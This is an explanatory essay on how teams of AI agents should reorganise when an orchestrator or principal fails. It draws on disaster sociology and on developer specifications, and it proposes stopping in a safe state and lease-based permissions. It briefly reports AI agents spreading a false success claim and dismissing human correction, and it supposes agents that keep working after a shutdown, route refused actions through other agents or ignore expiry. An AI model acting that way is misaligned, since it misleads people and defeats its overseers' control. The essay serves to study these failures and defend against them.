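# How multi-agent AI systems should reorganize when orchestration or hierarchy fails

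## How teams of AI agents are directed and how direction fails

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. To fix a software bug, for instance, an agent might read the code, change it, run the tests and try again if they fail. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that developers wrap around such a model. This software carries out the model's commands, feeds back the results and stores a memory of earlier steps.

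Developers increasingly run agents in teams because a single agent is slow on large jobs and can use only the material that fits in its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. In the usual kind of team, an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines the results. The agents act on behalf of a principal, the person or organization that authorizes them.

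Reid and colleagues stress that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe team, so testing each agent alone does not show how the team will behave. Much depends on the direction the agents get. "Controller failure" here means any state in which the orchestrator or the principal no longer gives usable direction, and what follows covers how a team should reorganize when that happens.

### Three arrangements

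Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, offers several ways to run agents together. Anthropic sorts them by who coordinates the work, whether the workers need to communicate with each other, and whether they edit the same files.

The simplest arrangement has one orchestrator and its workers. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the main agent sends each "subagent" a message summarizing its part of the job. The subagent works in its own context window, normally without seeing the earlier conversation, and sends back a summary. By default, up to twenty can run at once. Routing everything through the main agent keeps its context clear but also concentrates the risk. Reid and colleagues point out that workers generally cannot see the whole task, so when an orchestrator divides a job badly or picks the wrong specialist, every agent downstream inherits the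 mistake.

Adding layers turns this into a hierarchy. A Claude Code subagent can start other subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. An agent in the middle is a worker to the layer above and an orchestrator to the layer below, and its failure cuts off one branch of the team.

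The third arrangement is a group of peers without a leader. Claude Code comes close to it with "agent teams", an experimental feature that users must switch on. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, teammates message each other directly, and a teammate that finishes its task can claim the next free one from a shared list. File locking keeps two teammates from claiming the same task. However, a lead starts the teammates, creates the tasks and combines the findings, and it remains the lead for the whole session. The user cannot promote a teammate or transfer the leadership, so no teammate can take over if the lead fails.

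A team of equal agents is hard to run. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, first let agents of equal status coordinate through a shared file. Agents held their locks too long or failed while holding them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. A better locking method helped, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes. Cursor then split the roles. Planners, which could start sub-planners, created tasks; workers completed them; and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. With this structure, hundreds of workers could share one codebase, and in close to a week the team wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. This is a developer's account of its own product, without a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a team that loses its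 leader can lose more than scheduling, since Cursor's equal agents could see what the others were doing and still left the hard work undone.

### Coordination is not authority

An orchestrator has a coordination role and authority, which are easy to confuse. The coordination role is the job of assigning and sequencing work, and one agent can take it over from another. Authority is permission to act. It comes from a principal, and agents cannot create it among themselves.

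Claude Code is fairly strict about reserving approval for the human user. When a teammate needs permission for an action, the request appears in the lead's session for the user to answer. Another agent cannot consent on the user's behalf, and a teammate that was refused an action may not pass it to another teammate to get around the refusal. Subagents' reports reach the main agent under a header that, according to Anthropic, marks any approval claims inside them as carrying "no authority from you", the user. Plan approval is the one deliberate exception. When a teammate submits a plan, the software approves it in the lead's session at once, without a review by the lead or a prompt to the user. The edits and commands that follow still go through the permission checks.

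The user also gives teammates authority through the lead's settings. Teammates generally start with the lead's permission mode, and if the user has let the lead skip all permission checks, the whole team skips them too.

If an orchestrator crashes and one of its workers picks up the task list, that worker can tell the others what to do next. It does not gain permission to delete a database if the principal gave that permission only to the orchestrator. A team that confuses assigning work with approving it may halt work that a principal has already approved because nobody is left to assign it, or it may assume that whoever leads can also approve work.

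### Five controller failures

The simplest failure is that the orchestrator stops. Its program may crash, or its account may reach a usage limit. It can also stop by mistake. Anthropic warns that a lead agent sometimes decides the team is finished while tasks remain open.

A controller may instead be running but out of reach. Claude Code's agents exchange messages by writing to mailbox files, so a full disk can keep a worker's message from reaching the lead. A human principal may be asleep when a permission request arrives. In either case the worker gets no reply, just as it would if the controller had crashed. But an orchestrator that one worker cannot reach may still be directing the others, and replacing it would then give the team two leaders.

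In a silent failure, agents are still being directed, but wrongly and with no visible fault. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which injects faults into chains of agents to measure recovery, notes that a misrouted task still yields a plausible-looking answer. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* traces such an error in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents from different developers share goals and a group chat. The agents had built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and the charity Heifer International turned it down with a polite and probably automated reply. The agents recorded the reply as proof of the tool's value and wrote it into memory to include in all future outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million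 possible beneficiaries. The Village has no orchestrator in the usual sense. The agents were following their own notes, which had no visible fault.

Instructions can also conflict, as when a product manager tells a team of agents to release a feature today and a security officer tells it to freeze all changes. Developers have rules for some of these conflicts. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has at its core a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply. A ranking helps little when two principals each have a fair claim to direct the agents and nobody has said which comes first. It also works only if agents accept that what they are told is an instruction. The Village agents once spent a day looking for a document that they had hallucinated. Kozobarich reports that when humans told them it did not exist, they trusted their own logs of the search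 and treated the correction as gaslighting.

In the last kind of failure, the controller is running, reachable and consistent, but there is no permitted way to do the task. For example, an agent is told to make every test pass by evening, but the only possible fix is in files it may not edit. The useful response is to report that the task is impossible as set. If the orchestrator instead keeps giving the same task to new workers, it gives each of them a chance to look for a way around the rule.

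### How often the organization is at fault

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct figures on whether these problems come from the team's organization or would disappear with better models. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours studying a set of 150 records of agent teams working on programming and mathematics problems, and built a list of failure types from what they saw. The list, called MAST, has fourteen types. Three annotators refined the definitions until they applied them consistently (an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 records from seven systems, with an agreement score of 0.77 against the human experts. The teams failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the system.

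| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
| :- | :- | :- |
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognizing that the task is complete (12.4%); departing from the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against their own reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

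The first two rows add up to three quarters of failures, but Cemri and colleagues do not attribute that total to organization, and their categories would only weakly support doing so. An agent that acts against its own reasoning, for example, could do so alone. The two types that most plainly require another agent, withholding information from it and ignoring its input, together make up less than 3% of failures.

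Cemri and colleagues' better evidence comes from changing the organization while keeping the same model. In ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, the agent acting as product chief sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the last word raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check of the finished program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. These gains show that organization matters, though task completion stayed low even after the changes. The model matters too. In another system, MetaGPT, teams running on GPT-4o had 39% fewer "system design" failures than teams with the same design running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cemri and colleagues only conjecture that better models alone will not be enough, and that caution seems justified.

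The models in the study are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often today's teams fail. MAST's list of failure types also has gaps. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared the list with failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found that 63% of these belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The systems used to develop MAST all gave their agents a shared orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies further failures that arise only when agents serve separate principals and keep private information, such as one agent never discovering what another can do.

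The most important gap in MAST for understanding controller failure is that none of its fourteen failure types covers the loss of the orchestrator. MAST describes teams that went wrong while a controller was still nominally in charge, so it offers evidence about silent failure and bad division of work, but hardly any about what workers do once direction stops.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a hospital is replacing its booking software. An orchestrator and six worker agents are moving 60,000 appointment records from the old system to the new one. The old system has stopped taking bookings so that the records don't change during the move, and the new system won't take any until every record has been moved.

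The orchestrator crashes after 40,000 records. The workers are unaffected, can read both systems, and could work out together which 20,000 records are left. But no patient can book an appointment anywhere, and every hour of waiting adds to the harm.

Then a hospital manager messages the workers to abandon the move and put the old system back into service, while the software supplier, whose staff set up the migration, tells them to finish it and open the new one. Each instruction is sensible by itself, but carrying out half of each could leave some appointments in one system and some in the other. Nobody told the workers beforehand whose instructions take priority. A worker might solve the first problem, which concerns coordination, but this second problem concerns authority, and the six workers can't settle it by agreeing among themselves.

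There are three answers to what a team of agents should do when its direction stops, goes wrong or contradicts itself. The team can stop in a safe state, chosen in advance so that stopping does the least harm, and wait for a human. It can follow succession rules, fixed beforehand, that say who takes over coordination and when, along with rules on whose instructions prevail. Or it can improvise, departing from the plan or acting without one while the situation is still unfolding, but only within limits that its principals have set.

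## What people do in disasters when nobody can direct them

After an earthquake or an explosion, the officials who would normally give orders may be dead, out of reach or unaware of what has happened, and some work cannot wait for them. Since the 1950s, sociologists have studied how people act in these conditions. Much of this research comes from the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, which sends observers to disasters while the response is under way. Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, counts more than 535 field studies by the center since 1963.

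According to Quarantelli's summary, people in disasters are frightened but very rarely panic in the sense of fleeing wildly. Panic requires an unusual combination of a sudden threat to life in a small space, an escape route that still seems open, and nobody nearby who can help. It is therefore more likely in a nightclub fire than in a flooded town. Most survivors search for relatives and friends and do what they can for others without waiting for outsiders. Quarantelli estimates that over 90% of rescues begin this way.

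Figures for single disasters vary more. Twigg and Mosel (2017), in *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response*, reviewed 120 documents, most of them academic papers. They cite a study of seven settlements hit by the 1980 earthquake in southern Italy, where untrained people from the same village saved 90% of those rescued from collapsed buildings. For the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, estimates of the share that local people rescued run from 60% to 90%. Local people probably rescue so many more because they are nearby than because they are skilled. Rescuers save most lives in the first 24 hours, often before professional teams can arrive. Quarantelli says neighbors cannot operate on the injured, restore electric power or decide which agency is responsible for what.

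### Four kinds of group

Many theories of organization in 1968 assumed clear boundaries, formal roles and fixed lines of authority, which did not fit what researchers saw in disasters. That year, Russell Dynes and E. L. Quarantelli of the Disaster Research Center proposed sorting groups by whether their tasks were regular or new, and whether their structure (who works with whom and under whom) existed before the disaster. *Organizational Adaptation to Crises* (Dynes and Aguirre, 1976) sets out the four combinations.

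| Type | Structure | Tasks | Example |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Established | Old | Regular | Lincoln Tunnel police controlling traffic into New York on September 11, 2001 |
| Expanding | New | Regular | Red Cross volunteers running a shelter after a hurricane |
| Extending | Old | New | Circle Line, a New York tour-boat company, evacuating people on September 11 |
| Emergent | New | New | Residents who ran a support center during a 1970 fire in Southern California |

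The Red Cross counts as expanding because its disaster work is familiar but much of its workforce turns up only when there is a disaster. After September 11, the American Red Cross received 22,000 offers of help in two and a half weeks. A large organization can contain several types at once. One department may continue its usual work while people from another form a new group to deal with a new problem.

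Kendra and Wachtendorf's *Creativity in Emergency Response After the World Trade Center Attack* draws on earlier research to describe how an emergent group formed during the California fire. The civil authorities could not keep up with registering evacuees and asked the community for help. An officer of a women's club and her husband volunteered, and soon set up a system for tracking donations and giving tasks to new arrivals. They brought in a friend to help supervise. When exhausted firefighters began to arrive, the group adapted by providing cots, food and laundry. It eventually had five regular activities, including a stockroom and a communications desk that logged every telephone call.

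This group's tasks were all easy. Kendra and Wachtendorf point out that everyone knows how to make lists, answer phones and stack boxes, and that only the arrangement was new. "New tasks" in the typology therefore means tasks that are new to the group, even if its members already know how to do them.

To explain why disasters push groups away from the established type, Dynes and Aguirre distinguish two ways of coordinating. Under coordination by plan, people follow schedules and procedures fixed in advance, and a supervisor can easily see and punish departures. Under coordination by feedback, people keep sharing new information and adjusting to it. A theory that other sociologists had tested on ordinary organizations links feedback to a wide mix of occupations and an uncertain environment. It links planning to large differences in rank, because people far apart in rank talk to each other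 less. A disaster raises uncertainty, brings in unfamiliar people and reduces differences in rank, and all three changes favor feedback.

This argument draws on existing theory, without new measurements, but it accounts for a pattern that field researchers kept seeing. Police and fire departments that hold to their plans tend to refuse unfamiliar tasks and have trouble using volunteers, so other groups have to take on the tasks they refuse. Dynes and Aguirre add that reviewers often treat the high volume of messages in a disaster as a breakdown of coordination, even though coordination by feedback requires that volume.

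### When new groups form

Some disasters produce no emergent groups. Parr's *Group Emergence in Community Crises* (1969) compared three community crises in which such groups formed with two in which none did. Parr classed the conditions that favor these groups as social-psychological, cultural or structural.

Later findings that Twigg and Mosel collected fit these classes fairly well. On the social-psychological side, groups form when people see an urgent need, believe official organizations are not meeting it, and think citizens should. The cultural conditions would include shared values and a sense of responsibility to the community. The structural conditions would include agencies that have not yet mobilized, coordinate badly or put off decisions, as well as the family, neighborhood and workplace ties through which volunteers find each other.

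Five cases are too few to establish which of these conditions a group needs. But Parr's comparison is more useful than most because it includes two crises in which no groups emerged. A researcher who looks only at places where groups formed cannot tell why they formed there and not elsewhere.

Emergent groups are also unstable. According to Twigg and Mosel, they usually have little or no leadership structure, their members come and go, and some last only a few hours. The California group was unusually orderly, with supervisors and a stockroom.

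### The boat evacuation of Lower Manhattan

On September 11, 2001, people who fled south from the World Trade Center reached the water and could go no farther. Over the next nine or ten hours, ferries, tugs, tour boats and private craft carried several hundred thousand of them to New Jersey, Staten Island and other parts of New York. The exact number is unknown. Power & Motoryacht's *Excerpt from American Dunkirk* cites estimates of 300,000 from the South Street Seaport Museum and up to 500,000 from the Coast Guard. Kendra and Wachtendorf interviewed 100 participants for the book. In their earlier chapter, Coast Guard officials estimated between 500,000 and a million. Mulvaney, writing for History.com, counts about 800 mariners on at least 150 vessels.

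Mulvaney writes that boats had already been working for nearly two hours when the Coast Guard called for "all available boats" at 10:45 a.m. Professional Mariner's *A shining light in our darkest hour* quotes Imperatore of NY Waterway, the port's largest private ferry operator, who recalled "no central authority coordinating efforts at that time". The company's ferries stopped bringing commuters in and started taking them out. Circle Line moved about 30,000 people on six boats in much the same way. Some captains told Kendra and Wachtendorf that they did not hear about the Coast Guard's call until much later.

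Other companies deliberated first. At the tugboat firm Reinauer Transportation, staff and owners discussed how many boats to send, which ones counted as available, and whether to get involved at all. The crews had no official plan to follow, but Ken Peterson, the port captain, then told the tug captains that the owner was letting the boats go and that only volunteers should come. The safety director suggested taking extra flotation devices, oxygen, water and first-aid kits, and staff emptied the storerooms of anything else that looked useful.

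Traffic control came later, from an improvised base. Coast Guard Lieutenant Michael Day worked with the harbor pilots, who normally guide ships in and out of the port, aboard their vessel, the *Pilot Boat New York*. Coast Guard officers there, and later on a cutter, gave arriving boats assignments but did not try to control every trip. The crews of VIP Cruises, a dinner-boat company, took instructions from the Coast Guard for their first run, then chose their own destinations. Later that day they carried medical teams, dogs and body bags, and in the evening their boats took on gurneys to make a treatment area.

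In *Disaster behaviour (2)*, Evans quotes disaster researchers who thought it fortunate that nobody tried to impose "command and control" on the evacuation. Broadly, nobody dictated the routes, but movement in the harbor was less free than this suggests. Police and Coast Guard boats repeatedly stopped the VIP crew on the way to Manhattan, until one of them called up an escort. Kendra's own account, in a University of Delaware article, is more careful, describing what leadership there was as relying on communication and on "letting things happen when they worked".

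The evacuation was also not entirely unplanned. The Coast Guard had plans for a catastrophic accident on a Staten Island ferry and for OPSAIL 2000, a gathering of sailing ships, and one officer called the evacuation an extension of its existing search and rescue plan. Most captains had never heard of these plans, but they had boats, radios, licensed crews, and a tradition of rescuing people in danger at sea, and they had long known the harbor and each other. A city with as many boats but without those ties might have done much worse.

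People also bent rules, with different kinds of permission. A vessel's Certificate of Inspection limits how many passengers it may carry. The Coast Guard authorized inspectors at the loading points to let boats exceed that limit when the inspectors judged it safe. Kendra and Wachtendorf explain that this gave the decision to people who could weigh the risk of overloading a boat against the risk of leaving people behind.

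Day went further than the inspectors, who were using authority that their organization had given them. Day claimed authority first and expected to answer for it later. To make room in one small harbor, Day had a string of expensive private yachts towed away without really knowing what permission that required. When someone objected that crews were refueling without a permit, Day made up a "hierarchy of laws doctrine" that allowed it in an emergency. Day's test was whether it would make sense to explain on the television program *60 Minutes* that a Coast Guard rule had slowed the evacuation.

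### Rebuilding the emergency operations center

New York's Office of Emergency Management had an advanced emergency operations center at 7 World Trade Center, where city agencies could coordinate their response to a disaster. Staff had to evacuate it after the September 11 attacks, and the building collapsed late that afternoon. The office moved through several temporary sites, with the help of a mobile communications van, before settling at Pier 92, a cruise-ship pier on the Hudson. The pier was available because the city had reserved it for a bioterrorism exercise on September 12. The office set up a new center there, including fax machines and carpet.

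Kendra and Wachtendorf arrived in New York on September 13, according to the University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk*. Their research team spent more than 750 hours observing the response, including planning meetings at the new center. They report that staff had to work with many more agencies than before, in a district whose streets had changed. Maps became one of the main needs. The old center had owned mapping equipment, but the operation on the pier grew much larger. City specialists, students and professors from local colleges, and staff from the software company ESRI worked side by side, and the unit eventually had a customer-service desk where responders ordered maps and picked them up later. ESRI staff in California built an online queue to track the requests.

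Unlike the boat evacuation, this case had a coordinator throughout. The attack destroyed the center's premises, but the office that ran it survived and kept coordinating while a new workforce formed around it. In the typology, it comes closest to an expanding organization, with something like an emergent group in the mapping unit. The Social Science Research Council's *Strength of a City* describes the management of the response as continuing "uninterrupted" through the worst of the crisis. That may be too generous, because a McKinsey review for the New York Police Department found that police leaders had no central point for collecting and checking information that day and acted largely on what they could see for themselves.

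Improvising at the pier also made work for other people. In the middle of the response, the office introduced E-Team, a program it had only recently chosen for tracking supply requests. Hardly anyone knew how to use it, and a logistics officer complained that an emergency was a bad time to bring in new software. Yet it reduced duplicate deliveries, and staff already knew it well when an airliner crashed shortly after leaving Kennedy airport that November. Two city departments also quarreled over the stations for washing down trucks, because health officials wanted them at once and engineers wanted time to design heated ones that would still work in December.

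The office also had to create a new system of access badges because the old visitor badges had been destroyed with the building. For safety and security, it gave construction supervisors a limited number of badges, sometimes too few for the work. One supervisor with about twenty badges sent in twenty workers, had one of them carry the badges back out, and used them to bring in nineteen more at a time. Kendra and Wachtendorf rightly present this as a creative way to get the work done, but it also put more people in a dangerous area than the city had allowed, with badges that did not identify who was wearing them.

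### Who coordinated on the radio

*Emergent Coordinators in the World Trade Center Disaster* (Petrescu-Prahova and Butts, 2008) analyzes radio transcripts from the morning of September 11, whereas most accounts of that day rely on memory. The Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center site and also runs airports, tunnels and a rail line, released the transcripts after a lawsuit by the *New York Times*. The paper uses 17 of them, one per channel, with 15,830 transmissions in all. Each transcript begins just after the first plane struck. Those from inside the World Trade Center run for about an hour and a quarter, and the others for about three and a half hours. Nine channels were used by police and security units, and the other eight by people without emergency training, such as elevator staff and maintenance workers.

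Much of the talk was about where to meet. On one channel, a worker named Jerry reported that someone was chasing her group away from its street corner. A colleague, John, suggested a square at 125 Broadway. She agreed, and he told a third colleague, Frank, to go there. When Frank turned out to be somewhere else, John moved the meeting point again. Nobody on the channel appears to have ordered John to do this.

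To find coordinators, Petrescu-Prahova and Butts drew a network for each channel, with an arrow from one person to another if the first had sent the second at least one message. They then calculated two numbers for everyone:

- Degree is the number of people someone exchanged messages with.
- Betweenness measures how far someone links the others. For each pair of other people, it takes the share of the shortest routes between them that pass through this person, and it adds up those shares.

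A person can score high on one measure and low on the other. A member of a large, close team may have many contacts who all talk to each other directly, while someone with only two contacts may be the sole link between two groups. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts counted as coordinators only people above the 90th percentile on both measures.

They then inferred who had a formal coordinating role from words such as "dispatcher", "desk", "command" or "control" in the names or titles people used on the air.

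| | Became coordinators | Did not | Share that became coordinators |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Formal coordinating role | 24 | 73 | 24.7% |
| No such role | 161 | 1,724 | 8.5% |

About 87% of the coordinators had no formal coordinating role. People without one made up about 95% of everyone on the air, so those with a formal role were nearly three times as likely as the others to become coordinators. Even so, three quarters of those with a formal role did not become one. Reserving the radio for designated coordinators would have cut off most of the people others were relying on, which is a difficulty for schemes that assign these roles beforehand, such as the Incident Command System used in the United States.

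Formal coordinators made up 18.8% of coordinators on the police and security channels and 9.9% on the others. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts had expected trained units to rely more on their formal coordinators, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The two kinds of channel also had a similar structure, with a few people linking many who did not otherwise talk to each other. Work that morning was decentralized across the organization as a whole but fairly centralized within each small group.

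The study has no transcripts from an ordinary day for comparison, so some of the "emergent" coordinators may have been doing what they always did. It would also count a supervisor whom colleagues called by first name as having no formal role. It could not include messages to "all units", which may make dispatchers look less central than they were. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts also could not measure whether the coordination was any good, and they can only suggest why particular people became central. Others may have called whoever they had just heard on the air, or the work may have fallen to those who happened to be somewhere safe.

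### How strangers work out who knows what

John and Jerry were colleagues, but emergent groups often bring strangers together. In a team that has worked together for years, each member knows what the others are good at and whom to ask, which psychologists call a transactive memory system. *Coordinating Expertise Among Emergent Groups Responding to Disasters* (Majchrzak et al., 2007) applies this theory to emergent groups, whose members may be relief workers, company employees or passersby. It concludes that the theory needs extending in three areas: how expertise affects who does which task, how a group functions when nobody can check the expertise its members claim, and how the group combines its members' knowledge. The paper is theoretical and does not test how often groups get these things right, but each problem is easy to find in the September 11 cases.

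Tasks often went to whoever was there. When Dennis Miano of VIP Cruises needed a crew for the *Royal Princess*, a large dinner boat, the captain of a nearby sailing vessel came aboard to help. So did two foreign tourists who had never worked on a boat. This worked because Miano and the other captain had the necessary skills and could tell the tourists what to do. A crew made up only of tourists presumably could not have taken the boat out.

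Twigg and Mosel report that agencies have no time in a disaster to check volunteers' qualifications or criminal records, and often cannot tell where a volunteer would be most useful. One mariner in the boat evacuation said that people mostly carried supplies, but now and then somebody would have an idea, and the others went along with it if it sounded decent. They got around the lack of checks by judging the suggestion instead of the person. That seems reasonable for questions everyone present can judge, such as where to tie up a boat, but it offers less protection when only an expert could spot the mistake.

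Membership also changes constantly, so what a group learns about its members may be of no use once they leave. The boat crews had an advantage because many of them already knew each other.

### Duplicated work, missed tasks and crowds

After the Kobe earthquake, volunteer groups had no central coordinator and duplicated each other's work. They eventually solved the problem by forming an umbrella body, the Nishinomiya Volunteer Network, to coordinate them and deal with the government.

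Tasks that nobody does are harder to notice. Quarantelli gives examples of work that belongs to no agency in normal times, such as listing missing persons or handling large numbers of bodies. Somebody eventually has to do this work, but without prior planning it may take a while to decide who. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts cite earlier field research which found that when nobody organized rescue, medical care and traffic control, people left some tasks undone and even did some that were counterproductive. They also describe what researchers call the "Robinson Crusoe" syndrome, in which each group acts as if it were alone on an island and fails to pass on information, even though its radios work.

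Too many volunteers can also get in the way. Between 30,000 and 40,000 arrived unasked at the World Trade Center site, according to Twigg and Mosel. Such crowds block roads, and many volunteers bring no food, shelter or protective clothing, so they use up supplies meant for victims. After the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, an official complained that troops sent for relief work ended up looking after volunteers. Untrained rescuers can be dangerous as well. They made it harder to free people from collapsed buildings after the 1995 earthquake in Sakhalin, Russia, and in Mexico City in 1985 a Red Cross official was sent to the disaster zone to stop teenagers from attempting rescues.

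Groups that look after their own members may leave others out. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, well-connected groups in Port-au-Prince reached the aid agencies and got shelter, while poorer people with fewer connections went without. In Tamil Nadu, India, after the 2004 tsunami, social ties sped up recovery for some people but made it harder for women, migrants, Dalits and Muslims. During Hurricane Katrina, some groups even made rules that did serious harm.

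### Which groups researchers study

The drawbacks of acting without direction are probably larger than the published cases suggest, because researchers tend to study groups that succeeded. An emergent group that falls apart after two hours leaves few records and nobody obvious to interview. Most research also begins after the initial emergency has passed, by which time the short-lived groups have disbanded.

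Kendra and Wachtendorf's chapter is also biased toward successes, because they adopt a definition of creativity that requires an action to be both new and effective. An improvisation that failed would not count. They do discuss the trouble that creative acts caused for other people, as with the new software, but that is different from looking for failed attempts. Their best-known case, the boat evacuation, was also an enormous success. Failures do appear in the literature, such as the Mann Gulch fire of 1949, which killed thirteen firefighters, but a handful of famous failures and a larger number of successes cannot give a success rate.

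The radio study avoids part of this problem because the transcripts include everyone who used a channel, whether or not their efforts achieved anything. Parr's comparison avoids another part by including crises in which no group formed. Neither study measures how well emergent groups perform.

The research is also narrow. Twigg and Mosel found mostly single case studies, biased toward a few richer countries and toward sudden disasters in politically stable places. They found very little on what emergent groups do in long crises, or in cities where government has failed or people are already fighting.

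## The case for stopping and waiting for a human

The captains who evacuated people from Lower Manhattan didn't need permission to help strangers, but AI agents may do only what a principal has allowed. On one view, a team of agents left without direction should therefore stop in a safe state and wait for a person.

### The argument

The argument assumes that agents act only on delegated authority. If a worker agent does something that nobody permitted, a good result does not make the act authorized. Lieutenant Day, who had the yachts towed away on September 11, had a rank and a career to lose. An agent has neither, so the people who deployed it must answer for what it did, including things they never agreed to.

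Worker agents also cannot tell what they are still authorized to do once the orchestrator is gone. The principal may have withdrawn a permission in a message that never arrived, or might withdraw it if they knew what has happened since. Workers see only that messages have stopped, which happens both when the orchestrator crashes and when a person shuts it down because the project is going wrong. In the second case, workers that carry on are defeating the shutdown.

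The last premise is that a pause can usually be undone, while an unauthorized act often cannot. Stopping for three hours makes the work three hours late, but a team that deletes the wrong database, pays the wrong supplier or emails 10,000 patients may not be able to repair the damage.

The middle premise proves less than it seems to. A hospital that approved the copying of 60,000 records did not change its mind because a program crashed. The workers have lost the means of checking the approval, which matters a great deal for some actions and hardly at all for others. A rough calculation separates them. Let *q* be the chance that the principal would no longer want the action, *H* the cost of having done it in that case, *c* the cost of each hour of waiting and *w* the expected wait in hours. Waiting is the better choice when

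*q* × *H* > *c* × *w*.

Suppose that waiting costs $200 an hour and a person should answer within three hours, so waiting would cost up to $600. If there is a 2% chance that the principal has changed plans, deleting the old records at a possible loss of $500,000 has an expected cost of $10,000, so the worker should wait. Copying another batch that someone could erase for $50 has an expected cost of only $1, so the worker might as well continue.

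Leaving this calculation to the agents is a problem because they would have to estimate *q* and *H* when nobody can check their estimates. Someone who favors stopping can reply that people should sort the actions beforehand, and that any unsorted action should wait.

### What developers have written down

Microsoft comes closest to the plain version of this view. In September 2026 its AI division published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which should guide the development of its own models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). It also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning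 (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). Microsoft's guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026). Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* took the same position a year earlier, rejecting an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" in favor of AI "within limits". Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft when it published it, so nobody knows how well its models would follow the rules under pressure.

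OpenAI gives its models more discretion. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 29, 2026 version, the company wants models to use judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old. Under the spec, models should seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives, and should actively support attempts to correct them or shut them down. They should not get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action, which in a team would rule out handing a forbidden step to another worker. They should also treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or test, unless explicitly told otherwise. That rule is useful here because an agent that thinks it is in a test may see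 no reason to stop.

Earlier versions show OpenAI moving between having models ask and having them proceed. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) told models to default to inaction when two of its own platform-level principles conflicted, but this did not cover disagreements between two customers. That October, OpenAI (2025) advised them to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask about those where appropriate. By March 2026, OpenAI expected agents to fill in unstated details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. The latest version moves the rule on side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where users can override it. Mowshowitz regrets that change and also complains, more broadly, that many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An orchestrator disappearing halfway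 through a job would be one such case.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats the delay from waiting for a human as a drawback. On long autonomous tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to reduce that delay, such as asking a person a question and working on something else in the meantime, or making choices that are clear and reversible. Anthropic considers a pause most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. Claude may also report that it sees no way to do a task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than subverting a safeguard.

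None of the three companies lets a model get around a restriction to finish a task. They differ on how much an agent may do while it waits, and only Microsoft's ranking comes close to treating the wait as having no downside. All three documents also depend on the model noticing that it should stop, but engineers can make a team of agents stop whether or not the agents notice.

### How permission runs out

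In distributed computing, the usual way to make a machine stop when it loses contact is the lease, which Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed in 1989 for computers that share files. A lease is a permission with an expiry time. The holder may act until that time and must renew the lease to continue. Nobody has to send an order to stop, so the method works even when orders can no longer reach the holder.

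In a team of agents, the orchestrator sends each worker a regular signal that renews the worker's permission for a short period. If the signals stop, the worker finishes or undoes its current step. It then writes a checkpoint recording what it has done, what it was doing and what remains, so that someone can later resume without guessing. After that, it enters the safe state and stays there until a person, or a controller that a person has authorized, renews the permission.

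Suppose that in the hospital's migration, the orchestrator renews permission every 10 seconds, each renewal lasts 60 seconds, and a worker moves records in batches of 50 that take 20 seconds each. The orchestrator crashes just after sending a renewal.

| Seconds since the last renewal | What happens |
| :- | :- |
| 10 and 20 | The worker notes a missed signal and carries on |
| 30 | After the third miss, the worker starts no new batch |
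| 50 at the latest | The worker has finished the batch in hand |
| 55 at the latest | The worker has written its checkpoint |
| 60 | Permission expires, and both booking systems reject any further change from the worker |

The final row matters most because it does not rely on the agent. The booking systems check the expiry time themselves, so a worker that has miscounted, or has decided that its job is too important to interrupt, still cannot write anything. The five spare seconds allow for small differences between clocks.

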